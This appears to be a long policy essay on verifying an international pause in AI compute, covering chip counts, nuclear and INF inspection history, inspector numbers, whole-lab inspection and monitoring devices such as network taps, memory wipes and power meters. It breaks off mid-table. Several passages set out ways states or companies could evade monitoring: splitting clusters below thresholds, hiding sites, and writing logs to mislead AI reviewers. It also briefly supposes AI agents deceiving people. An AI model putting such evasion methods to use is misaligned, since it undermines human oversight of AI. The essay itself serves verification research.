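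New chips would keep arriving during the count. If the stock doubles every nine months, a world with 20 million chips would gain about 1.6 million in the next month. Governments would have to stop deliveries during the count or register every new chip as it leaves the factory.

### What a small gap leaves

According to Chip Briefing, the figure of 20 million comes from the New York Times, which used Epoch AI's estimate for July 2026. It is somewhat out of date but good enough to show what a gap in the count would mean. Suppose every unaccounted-for chip works, belongs to one secret project and runs all year, with the same chip speed and training run size as in the earlier example.

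| Share of chips matched | Chips unaccounted for | Large training runs possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2,000,000 | about 250 |
| 98.5 percent | 300,000 | about 38 |
| 99 percent | 200,000 | about 25 |

A 90 percent match would be nearly useless. Even with a 98.5 percent match, which is Plan A's tracking goal, the missing chips would have as much computing power as the largest AI data centre in the world in June 2025, if each chip is as powerful as an H100. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 100,000 in September 2024. So each improvement in the count would set a secret project back only a few months in hardware.

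The uncounted remainder also matters more as the cut gets deeper. After a 99 percent cut, 200,000 chips would be running legally worldwide. A project that had hidden 1 percent of the original stock would have as much compute as everyone else combined.

This is the worst case, because many of the unmatched chips would be broken, in transit or listed under the wrong serial number, and others would belong to unconnected small owners. But the percentages can also be too reassuring, because they measure only how many recorded chips officials have found and leave out any chips made in a secret factory.

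### How small a cluster to count

Whether the count can reach 99 percent depends partly on which owners have to report. If only sites with at least 5,000 chips had to report, 20 million chips could fill at most 4,000 such sites. With the 16-chip threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, they could fill up to 1.25 million. The real numbers would be far lower because most chips are in very large data centres, but the small sites would still take up most of the inspectors' time.

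Suppose that 2 percent of the world's chips, or 400,000, are in universities, hospitals and small companies, in clusters of 40 on average. That makes 10,000 sites. If each team checked one site a day for 200 days a year, it would take 50 teams to check them all in a year. Skipping these sites would leave the count at most 98 percent complete, below a 98.5 percent target.

Cheats can also avoid a high threshold by keeping each site below it. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They think a state would gladly pay for this even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and would be hard to tell from any other medium-sized data centre.

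It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but these were large and had excellent connections. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. A network of a few dozen sites, each with thousands of chips, therefore seems a much more serious danger than a network of thousands of university clusters.

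Better training methods make any fixed threshold weaker over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about 560 chips at the end of a two-year pause could do what 5,000 could do at the start.

A sensible compromise would be a low threshold for declarations and a high one for routine visits. An owner of 40 chips would fill in a form, and inspectors would visit a random few percent of such owners. The thresholds should apply to all the chips an owner controls, because otherwise a company could avoid routine visits by splitting its chips among 20 small rented buildings.

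### Looking for chips that nobody declared

A count based only on public information would miss most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers but covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a consistent pattern of chip diversion in six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the amount diverted. Governments can do better because they have spies, satellites and the power to demand documents.

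*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods that need no permission from the suspected country. Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment and detect waste heat. Power data can reveal a building that uses far more electricity than its stated purpose requires. Customs and bank records can show who bought the hardware. The paper also describes a way around each method. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power station or buy through shell companies.

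Large secret sites are easier to detect than small ones. If 5,000 chips need 6 megawatts, a site with 300,000 would need about 360 megawatts and would be very hard to hide. The same chips spread across 60 smaller buildings would barely show up in power data, and satellites struggle to tell AI data centres from ordinary ones.

But 60 buildings also need 60 sets of builders, electricians and guards. If each site had only a 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 95 percent. Splitting up a secret project therefore makes it harder to find by satellite but more likely to be revealed by an informer. The chances would not be fully independent, because a state that is good at hiding one site is probably good at hiding the others.

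This is why whistleblowers may be more useful than another satellite. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards and safe residence abroad, since an informer in a secret state project risks much more than one in a bank. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews with staff, in case their employer blocks other ways of reporting.

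Intelligence mostly helps inspectors decide where to look. They then have to get inside, and an agreement that admits them only to declared sites would keep them out of the undeclared sites they most need to check.

### How long nuclear inventories took

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Under a standard safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state must submit its first inventory of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force, which gives it one to two months. States that have accepted the additional protocol, the agency's stronger set of rules, have 180 days to submit a broader declaration that covers research, mines and buildings at nuclear sites.

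South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September. It submitted its inventory of nuclear material on 30 October, the last permitted day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency arrived in November. They then had to find out whether the country had declared everything. The main difficulty was a plant that had enriched uranium since the 1970s. Inspectors went through years of its operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and compared the estimate with the declared amount.

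In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of anything missing. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The uranium from the weapons was in the declared inventory, so the agency had not been wrong about the material, but it could not be confident until it had examined the whole weapons programme, which took until the autumn of 1993. The agency formally concluded only in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

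The declaration took 44 days, and a reasonably confident answer on whether it was complete took about two years, in a country that had given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it. North Korea did not cooperate in the same way. It joined the treaty in 1985 and was supposed to have a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but the agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. It submitted its first inventory within a month. Inspectors soon found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two suspicious sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and they never completed the inventory.

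Chips should be easier to count than uranium in some ways. They have serial numbers, whereas inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, with some error each time. Chip records also cover a few years instead of two decades. But chips give off no radiation, fit in a suitcase and have many more owners.

If the United States and China both cooperated, they could plausibly have declarations within two months and finish inspecting the large sites within six. They would probably need one to two years, the whole length of the pause, to be confident that neither side was hiding a few hundred thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking existing chips well before any agreement, and the smuggling figures support starting early. Investigators can still use invoices and shipping records to trace a chip that went missing last month, but after three years the companies involved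 may no longer exist.

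## Recruiting and sending inspectors

To check a chip count, governments need inspectors who can enter another country's data centres and compare the equipment with a list. No country has a corps of them, so governments would have to recruit, train and transport one before or during the pause. The United States did this for Soviet missile bases in 1988, and its first inspectors were at work in about seven months.

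The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, after talks that had begun in October 1981, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty*. The Americans had been proposing inspections on Soviet soil for more than 30 years, but they had no inspectors to send when the Soviets agreed.

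### From a vacant office to Soviet missile bases

In early December 1987 a ten-person military task force under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel began planning the inspections. Daniel later said it had no money, staff or organisation to work with, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the agency that grew out of this work.

The task force recommended putting a new inspection agency in the Defense Department because the department had 3.3 million people. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an obvious candidate to run the inspections, had only 188 people and $29 million a year. Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. On 8 February, 40 service members and two civilians reported for work in a vacant office in southeast Washington.

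Their director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had served as an attaché in Moscow. He knew he would not have time to develop a full training programme or detailed guidance, so he chose the team chiefs himself and relied on their judgment. Most of the first 20 chiefs had at least 15 years of service and spoke Russian. By mid-March the agency had found 200 inspectors.

Lajoie's senior staff wanted to postpone the rehearsals because several team chiefs were unavailable, but he insisted on starting on 7 April. Over the next weeks the teams held mock inspections at American missile sites in the United States and Europe, speaking Russian and using the real site diagrams. An officer who took part later said it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes during the rehearsals. American and Soviet officials also met three times that spring and settled more than a hundred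 practical questions, such as how inspectors' aircraft would refuel and whether inspectors could carry a flashlight.

| Step | Date | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| President orders the agency's creation | 15 January 1988 | 38 |
| First staff report for work | 8 February | 62 |
| First mock inspection | 7 April | 121 |
| Treaty enters into force | 1 June | 176 |
| First inspection begins | 2 July | 207 |
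| Baseline inspections end | 29 August | 265 |

The Soviet Union had declared 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States had declared 31, on its own territory and in Western Europe. Each side had 60 days to visit the other's sites, using teams of up to ten people drawn from a list of at most 200 inspectors.

Under the INF Treaty, an inspection team flew to an agreed airport, such as one in Moscow, and only then named the site it wanted to see. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the host had one hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours. They counted the missiles, launchers and other equipment, and the two team chiefs signed a report of the numbers without judging whether anyone had broken the treaty. The first inspection, at a missile base in Byelorussia,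 took about eight hours.

American teams made 114 inspections, which covered 129 of the 130 sites. The remaining site, a missile factory at Votkinsk, got resident inspectors instead. Soviet teams finished their 31 inspections in the same period. The inspections generally confirmed what each side had declared.

### Why it went so fast

The agency borrowed most of what it needed from the armed forces, which already had Russian linguists, missile specialists and officers who had served in Moscow. The Air Force also had planes. Leasing a fleet would have cost more than $50 million a year, and scheduled commercial flights could not meet the nine-hour limit. For a compute pause, a government could borrow the planes and interpreters, but it employs few people who know AI data centres well.

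The inspectors also knew what to look for, because the treaty's annexes gave the coordinates of each site, the number of missiles there, and photographs and measurements of each type. Inspectors in a compute pause would have no such list until owners had declared their chips, so the count would have to come before inspections.

The agency was also lucky to get two more months to prepare. Some experts had expected the treaty to enter into force by 1 April, with inspections starting a month later, but the Senate delayed its final debate until the two governments had clarified nine points, most of them about inspections.

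Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, adds that a total ban made the treaty easier to verify. If inspectors found a banned missile outside the sites where missiles awaited destruction, they did not have to determine its purpose. A compute pause would leave some chips running, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing on identical hardware.

The INF Treaty had one comparable case, at Votkinsk. The factory there had stopped making the banned SS-20 missile but was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which had a very similar first stage. Up to 30 resident American inspectors therefore watched its gate. They also had the right to X-ray railcars, but Richter writes that the scanning equipment took more than a year to install. In March 1989 the Soviets refused to let inspectors scan three railcars, and the dispute reached the foreign ministers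 before experts resolved it. Inspectors counted missiles at 129 sites in two months, but inspections took much longer to set up at the one site where they had to tell two similar missiles apart.

### The missiles that were on no list

The inspections missed 72 missiles. The Soviet Union had given Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany 24 SS-23s each about two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The United States asked Moscow about them only after an East German news report, according to the Associated Press (March 1990). By then, American inspectors had been working in the region for 20 months.

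More careful inspectors would not have found these missiles, because they had no right to search the bases of allied armies. Lajoie had said in 1988 that the treaty was not an "anytime/anywhere regime". Intelligence failed as well. Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman, complained in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that Washington had readily accepted a Soviet declaration of 200 SS-23s, and that Moscow then declared 39 more when the treaty entered into force.

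The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles of all types, and the inspectors' counts broadly matched that figure. If the 72 transferred missiles are included, the declaration left out almost 4 percent of the total. Whether or not the transfers broke the treaty, a government could do the same with AI chips by selling them to a friendly country before the declarations were due. The agreement would therefore have to cover past sales and give inspectors access in the countries that bought the chips.

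### Iraq and Syria

Iraq accepted inspections in 1991 because it had just lost a war, whereas the Soviet Union had agreed to them as part of a bargain. On 3 April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that it did. UNSCOM had few staff of its own and borrowed experts from governments. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on 15 May, 42 days after the order. UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June, 67 days after the order, according to its *Chronology of Main Events*.

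Inspectors gathered a great deal of evidence in the first months, despite heavy obstruction. In late June they chased trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq soon admitted to an enrichment programme it had not declared. In September inspectors found a large store of documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons work, and Iraqi officials took some of them back.

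Inspectors took much longer to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no such programme. According to the Washington Institute, inspectors concluded that summer that this was false, but they could not prove what Iraq had made. They visited its main production plant that year and were told that it made animal feed. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme only on 1 July 1995, when, according to UNSCOM, the evidence had become irrefutable. A fermenter can grow animal feed or anthrax, so inspectors who had been inside the plant still needed four years to establish what it was for. Chip clusters present a similar problem, because the same cluster can run a medical model or train a dangerous one.

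The mission in Syria started even faster. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September. An advance team arrived in Damascus four days later, and the destruction of equipment began under inspectors' supervision on 6 October. The inspectors came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which already had trained staff and written procedures.

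During a civil war, Syria made its declared production equipment unusable by the end of October 2013, and ships carried away the last of its roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by 23 June 2014. But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

| Mission | Clock starts | First inspection | Achieved within a year | Missed |
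|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Signature, 8 December 1987 | 207 days | Visits to 129 of 130 Soviet sites | 72 missiles in three allied countries |
| Iraq | Security Council resolution, 3 April 1991 | 42 days | Exposure of a secret enrichment programme | Proof of the biological weapons programme, until 1995 |
| Syria | Security Council resolution, 27 September 2013 | 9 days | Removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Undeclared chemical weapons |

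Inspectors reached Syria so quickly because the inspectorate already existed. If governments had a trained reserve of AI inspectors, they could probably send the first ones within weeks of a decision. In all three cases, though, inspectors dealt well with what the host had declared but badly with what it had not, however early they arrived. This problem was worse in Iraq and Syria because their governments had agreed under threat and kept looking for ways to hold something back. Nobody could put the United States or China under that kind of pressure, so a compute pause would depend on the kind of bargain that produced the INF Treaty.

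### Whose inspectors

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, while UNSCOM and the OPCW inspected on behalf of many countries. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared these models in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, 95 percent of the mechanisms relied on the states' own inspectors, and in treaties among many states, 47 percent relied on inspectors from an international institution.

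The analysis came from a two-day workshop in April 2026. It records what the treaties provided for, so it offers little evidence of whether inspectors caught violations, but it is still a fair guide to what governments will accept. A pause that began with a deal between the United States and China would probably start with each country inspecting the other's sites. The two governments could set this up without waiting for a new organisation to hire staff.

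The many-country model has advantages once more states join. Two states can arrange visits to each other, but a hundred states would find it very hard to arrange all their visits pair by pair. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also think other governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's report as political. For these reasons, they want a new international inspectorate built specifically for AI. Governments could later lend it their national inspectors, much as they lent experts to UNSCOM.

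### How many inspectors data centres would need

Nobody has published a complete list of large AI sites. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* comes closest, but its roughly 500 systems are only a fraction of the world's total. Some of these systems share a site and some are fairly small, so 500 is only a rough low estimate of the number of sites. The chip count gave an upper limit of 4,000 sites with at least 5,000 chips each.

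In 1988, 20 American teams inspected 129 sites in 60 days, an average of 6.45 sites per team, or one every 9.3 days. Each inspection took at most one day, and the team spent the rest of the time travelling, resting and preparing. Teams that lived in the host country could go straight from one site to the next, and might inspect one every four days, including two days in the building.

| Sites | Pace of each team | Inspectors needed to finish in 60 days | Time needed by 200 inspectors |
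|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One site every 9.3 days | 780 | 233 days |
| 500 | One site every 4 days | 340 | 100 days |
| 4,000 | One site every 9.3 days | 6,200 | 5.1 years |
| 4,000 | One site every 4 days | 2,670 | 2.2 years |

An agency the size of the one in 1988 could therefore visit 500 sites well within a one-year pause, even at the old pace. If there were 4,000 sites, it could not visit them all within two years at either pace, so governments would need many more inspectors or would have to visit the biggest sites and check a sample of the others.

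The work would also fall unevenly on the two sides. If sites were distributed like compute, about 360 of the 500 would be in the United States, 50 in China and 90 elsewhere. At the 1988 pace, the United States would need eight teams to visit the Chinese sites in 60 days, while China would need 56 to visit the American ones. China probably has more sites than its share of compute suggests, because it has fewer of the best chips and may spread them over more buildings. Even so, China would have to recruit more inspectors, and the United States would have to provide more escorts, since the host has to accompany every foreign team.

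Inspectors need permission from the host governments to visit the 90 sites elsewhere. On 11 December 1987, three days after signing the INF Treaty, the United States signed an inspection agreement with the five European countries that hosted its missiles. Those countries were close allies. Governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia that had spent billions on data centres might want something in return for opening them to inspectors.

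These figures cover a single round of visits. Staffing one post day and night takes about five inspectors, allowing for shifts, weekends and leave. Two permanent posts at each of the 50 largest sites would therefore take about 500 inspectors, unless seals and remote monitoring replaced some of them.

### Reading a laboratory's logs

Counting the chips and switching most of them off does not reveal what the rest are doing. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, argue that inspectors could find this out without new technology. Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad access to the buildings and staff. They could also read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work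 logs, code and records of chip use.

Most of these records already exist. Choussat and Khoja point out that AI companies save logs of their experiments and track who uses which chips, and that most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes. An inspector could start with the jobs that use the most compute. Suppose a company has permission to run a chatbot and some small safety experiments, and the records show that one job has occupied 20,000 chips for three weeks. The inspector can read the code and the engineers' messages about it, then question the engineers. To fool the inspector, the company would have to keep false code, messages and testimony consistent for weeks.

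The proposal is meant for a slowdown in which companies stay open and follow limits on, for example, AI systems doing AI research by themselves. It would suit a compute pause quite well, because it would only have to cover companies with running chips. Elsewhere, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off.

Inspectors who can read everything can also take home what they learn. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspections would not change much, because AI companies already leak through staff who change jobs, published research, spies and hackers. This is the weakest part of their case, since a spy gets fragments, often late and at some risk, whereas an inspector with an account would get the current code and an engineer to explain it. The stolen methods would also make cheating easier. If an inspector brought home a technique that halved the compute needed for training, a hidden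 cluster of 100,000 chips could do the work of 200,000.

Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads in each other's bases. But inspectors under the INF Treaty had much narrower access. They could measure a missile and view it from outside, and could look only into spaces large enough to hold a banned item. Only the host could take photographs. The resident inspectors at Votkinsk had no right to enter the factory. Both governments had decided what the other side needed to see and kept everything else closed.

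Other proposals stay closer to that precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would begin with trial inspections at only the largest clusters, with the inspections designed to protect trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests limiting staff interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. A company could also show inspectors the size and purpose of every job, then open the code only for jobs that looked suspicious. Inspectors would catch less this way, but a government that is ahead in AI is much more likely to agree.

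### Sites that inspectors are not invited to

Whole-lab inspection covers only the laboratories a government discloses. To find hidden ones, Choussat and Khoja rely on the chip count and the usual searches using satellite and power data. Even a good count could miss 200,000 chips, so inspectors in known companies would offer little protection against a secret state project with that many.

Inspectors might help a little to find secret projects by watching people. A secret project needs experienced engineers, and most of them work for the companies under inspection. If 40 senior researchers left one company in the same month, inspectors could ask where they had gone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors, so that an engineer who knew a declaration was false could report it. Scher and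 Thiergart think governments could have both interviews and whistleblower programmes working in less than a year.

A tip is useful only if inspectors can act on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft agreement, allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and until then other countries' officials could search vehicles and people leaving it. Staff could erase every log in that time, but they could hardly remove 5,000 chips unnoticed, because at eight chips per server they would have to carry out 625 heavy machines.

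The decision to send inspectors is the weak point, because the draft requires consensus in the agreement's executive council. Any member could block a visit, presumably including the suspected country or one of its allies. The requesting country and the country being inspected must also both approve the inspectors, which could cause further delay unless they had approved a long list in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not called for challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They would let unusual readings of compute use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove the diplomatic obstacle, but somebody would still have to set the threshold, and a hidden site might not send any readings.

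### Finding people who know enough

An inspector needs only modest training to check serial numbers. A technician who has worked in a data centre could do it, and a ten-person team might need one or two people who understand how the chips connect. Reading a laboratory's code is harder, because the inspector has to recognise a forbidden training run that its owners have disguised. Relatively few people could do this reliably.

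Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. An engineer in the middle of that range might have to take a pay cut of more than 90 percent to become an inspector.

But the total cost would be small for a government. A hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. By comparison, early estimates put the On-Site Inspection Agency's budget at more than $120 million a year (over $300 million in today's money). Public pay scales, which do not allow such salaries, are probably the harder problem. The law that created the inspectorate could make an exception, or companies could keep paying staff they lent to the government.

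A compute pause would also make recruitment easier, because it would leave many AI engineers without enough chips for their work. The military solved a similar problem in 1988 by turning missile officers into inspectors. Some of them had recently commanded or served in the units that the treaty was about to abolish.

China might not accept engineers from leading American companies, though, and the United States might not accept their Chinese counterparts. The engineers best able to spot a hidden training run would also be best able to remember useful methods and take them home. Each side could also object to the other's inspectors under the INF Treaty, but a missile officer who measured an SS-20 learned little about how to build one. Governments might settle on academics, retired engineers and specialists from other countries, who would be easier to accept but probably somewhat less capable.

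### Whether AI could do some of the reading

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use AI agents to search company records for possible violations. In a made-up example, a company runs 10,000 computing jobs a day and an inspector needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 inspectors working eight-hour days. If an AI system picked out the most suspicious 1 percent, four inspectors could check those. They would also need to check a random sample of the other jobs to estimate how many violations the system was missing.

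AI might also reduce the risk of exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a system that would read sensitive data inside the company and release only a harmless result, such as whether a model had stayed within a limit, so no foreign engineer would have to see the code.

Both sides would have to trust the system, however. If an American company had built it, Beijing might suspect that it would overlook American violations or smuggle out Chinese secrets in its reports. If each side brought its own system, the host would still worry that the reports could leak its secrets. The host could inspect every report before releasing it, but only if the reports were very short, perhaps a job number and a yes or no. The company under inspection could also write its code and logs to mislead the system. And if governments had ordered the pause because AI agents were deceiving people, they would have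 good reason not to let similar agents decide what inspectors looked at.

So AI could save the most labour in whole-lab inspections, starting with low-risk tasks such as sorting records. Except in translation, it would help much less with baseline inspections, where people have to open racks, read labels and look behind doors. Each INF team had at least two linguists, and at that rate the 78 teams in the calculation above would need at least 156. Software could now translate most of the documents and much of the conversation, though a team chief would probably still want an interpreter for disputes with an escort, such as over access to a locked room.

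## Monitoring devices that show what chips are used for

An AI chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. A count establishes where the chip is, and an inspector can see what it is doing during a visit, but somebody also has to know what it does between visits. The owner could prove this by handing over its code, models and customers' messages, but no company or government would give these to a rival. Engineers are therefore trying to build devices that confirm a few agreed facts about a chip's work and reveal nothing else. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), trusted and confidential checks could help keep tension between states over AI from escalating.

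A compute pause makes the task smaller because only the 1 to 10 percent of chips that stay on would need the more elaborate devices. If the world has 20 million chips, that is 200,000 to 2 million.

### Network taps and recomputation

Machines in a data centre exchange data as pulses of light in glass fibres. A network tap splits the light and sends a copy to a second device. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to existing data centres, either between the machines inside or where the cables connect to outside networks.

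A 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how taps could work between two governments that do not trust each other. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Anyone who has the data can calculate the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash or find different data that produce it. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

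Later, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data into a sealed room in the same building. Computers in the room, which have no outside connection, run the declared model on the recorded questions and compare the results with the recorded answers. Only a short, agreed message leaves the room, such as "match". An owner who cannot produce data that fit the hash fails the test. If the data fit but the computers get a different answer, either the owner described the work falsely or something broke.

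With random checks, a small room of computers can check a very large data centre. Suppose a data centre handles 10 million pieces of work a day, and 10,000 of them belong to a forbidden project. If the inspecting government checks 1,000 a day at random, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one forbidden piece on the first day and a 99.9 percent chance within a week.

The sealed room is the most sensitive part of the design, because its computers have access to the owner's secrets. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip has no hidden function. In three decades of trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, nuclear arms control researchers have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In the draft, each government therefore brings its own computers, and a third party adds another set. All the computers do the same calculation, and nothing leaves the room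 unless their results match. Both governments also monitor the outgoing cable, so that neither can slip extra information into the message.

The same model can give slightly different answers on two machines, because computers round off numbers and the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them. To make the answers match, the owner has to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. A proof of concept has used this method to reproduce a small model's calculations exactly, but its software still needs work to run efficiently.

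Taps are much better suited to checking a chatbot than a training run, because questions and answers are short, while chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. To monitor training, engineers would have to put the whole cluster behind taps or record random samples of the traffic inside it, and they do not yet know whether simple splitters can handle the fastest connections. A compute pause would forbid frontier training, so the taps would mostly have to confirm that chips were answering requests with an approved model.

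Even a perfect match does not show that the model's work was harmless. A person, or more likely software, still has to read the sampled data and decide whether the rules allowed that use. This is harder for a rule against dangerous research, which requires judgement, than for a rule such as "run only these twelve models".

The draft relies on deterrence to make up for such gaps. A government will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it hopes to gain. If the penalty is five times the gain, any chance above 20 percent is enough. This works for ordinary violations, but a government that expects a secret model to give it a decisive lead may care little about what happens once its rival finds out. For that kind of cheating, detection has to be early and nearly certain.

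### Clearing memory and cutting cables

Governments could also make the chips that keep running less useful for training. Training constantly changes a model, and the chips have to store the changed version somewhere. If inspectors regularly cleared all of a cluster's memory and let the owner reload only approved models, a secret training run would lose its progress.

An owner could pretend to clear a machine's memory, so the inspecting government needs proof. It can require the machine to fill its memory with numbers calculated from a secret starting value. It then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. The machine can answer in time only if it has stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

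*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes early tests that indicate how long wiping a large machine's memory might take. Amodo first cleared more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. It then ran tests on Nvidia H200 chips and estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Including the disks raises the estimate for a GB200 system to about 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply when a machine fills them completely. The drive Amodo tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160.

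A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 percent of the system's running time, which most owners could tolerate. A weekly wipe of 24 hours would take up 14 percent. Keeping the disks in a separate part of the building might avoid most of this downtime, but the inspecting government would then have to monitor what passed between the disks and the chips.

A cruder method is to hinder training by slowing the connections between racks of chips. Data centres usually have one network for serving users and a much faster one that lets racks work together. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes removing the fast network. Suppose inspectors also limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, which might be enough for serving text. A full update to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, so sending it would take about 28 hours, whereas ordinary training may exchange updates every few seconds.

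Operators can remove cables without revealing secrets, and inspectors can see whether the cables are gone. But the resulting limit on data transfer would be too low for services that produce a lot of video, and it would slow training less as researchers found methods that exchange less data.

### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors can record a chip's power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Power meters are the simplest of these sensors and are almost enough to check that a chip is off. For a running chip, the inspecting government compares the meter reading with the power that the owner's declared work should need. If a data centre with 5,000 chips should need 3 megawatts for its declared work but draws 5, it is probably doing undeclared work as well.

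The pattern of power use also helps indicate whether chips are training a model or serving users. It does not identify the model, so a power meter cannot distinguish an approved chatbot from a banned one. Power data also reveals relatively little to rivals, who might learn how busy a service is at different times of day but not how the model works.

The larger worry is that a foreign sensor might contain a listening device. Both governments could agree on a simple public design, scan every unit, take apart a few chosen at random and limit how much data a sensor can send. These steps are easier for a power meter than for almost any other device in the building.

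Sensors are imprecise, but those too crude to monitor a 90 percent cut in running chips might be good enough for a 99 percent cut. Suppose the readings leave 5 percent of the computing unexplained. After a 90 percent cut, with 2 million chips still running, the equivalent of 100,000 could be doing secret work, enough for one large training run a month if their owners could combine them. After a 99 percent cut, with 200,000 running, the same error would hide only 10,000 chips, which would need about ten months for one run.

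### Security features inside chips

Chips could in principle report what they are used for. Secure boot, a feature already common in computers, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log every job and sign the log with a key stored in the chip. Confidential Computing, a related feature, keeps data encrypted and lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's information. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on a model.

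If these features worked perfectly, they would prove more and leak less than any external device, because the chip has direct access to the code and data it uses. In practice, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in its own and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024.

Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, but fixing a hardware flaw means replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Beijing would also have to trust reports signed by Nvidia chips, and Washington would have to trust reports signed by Huawei chips. On-chip features, including the lock that Buterin's weekly signatures would need, are therefore a poor choice for a pause in the next year or two. Governments could start requiring better ones in the chips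 they buy afterwards.

### Four things to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by a team led by the US research organisation RAND, divides the problem into four parts. It covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and assumes that owners first declare their data centres and what they run there.

| What the inspecting government has to confirm | Example of a violation | Devices and checks that would help |
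|---|---|---|
| Declared work took place as described | An owner reports a chatbot but trains a model | Network taps and recomputation |
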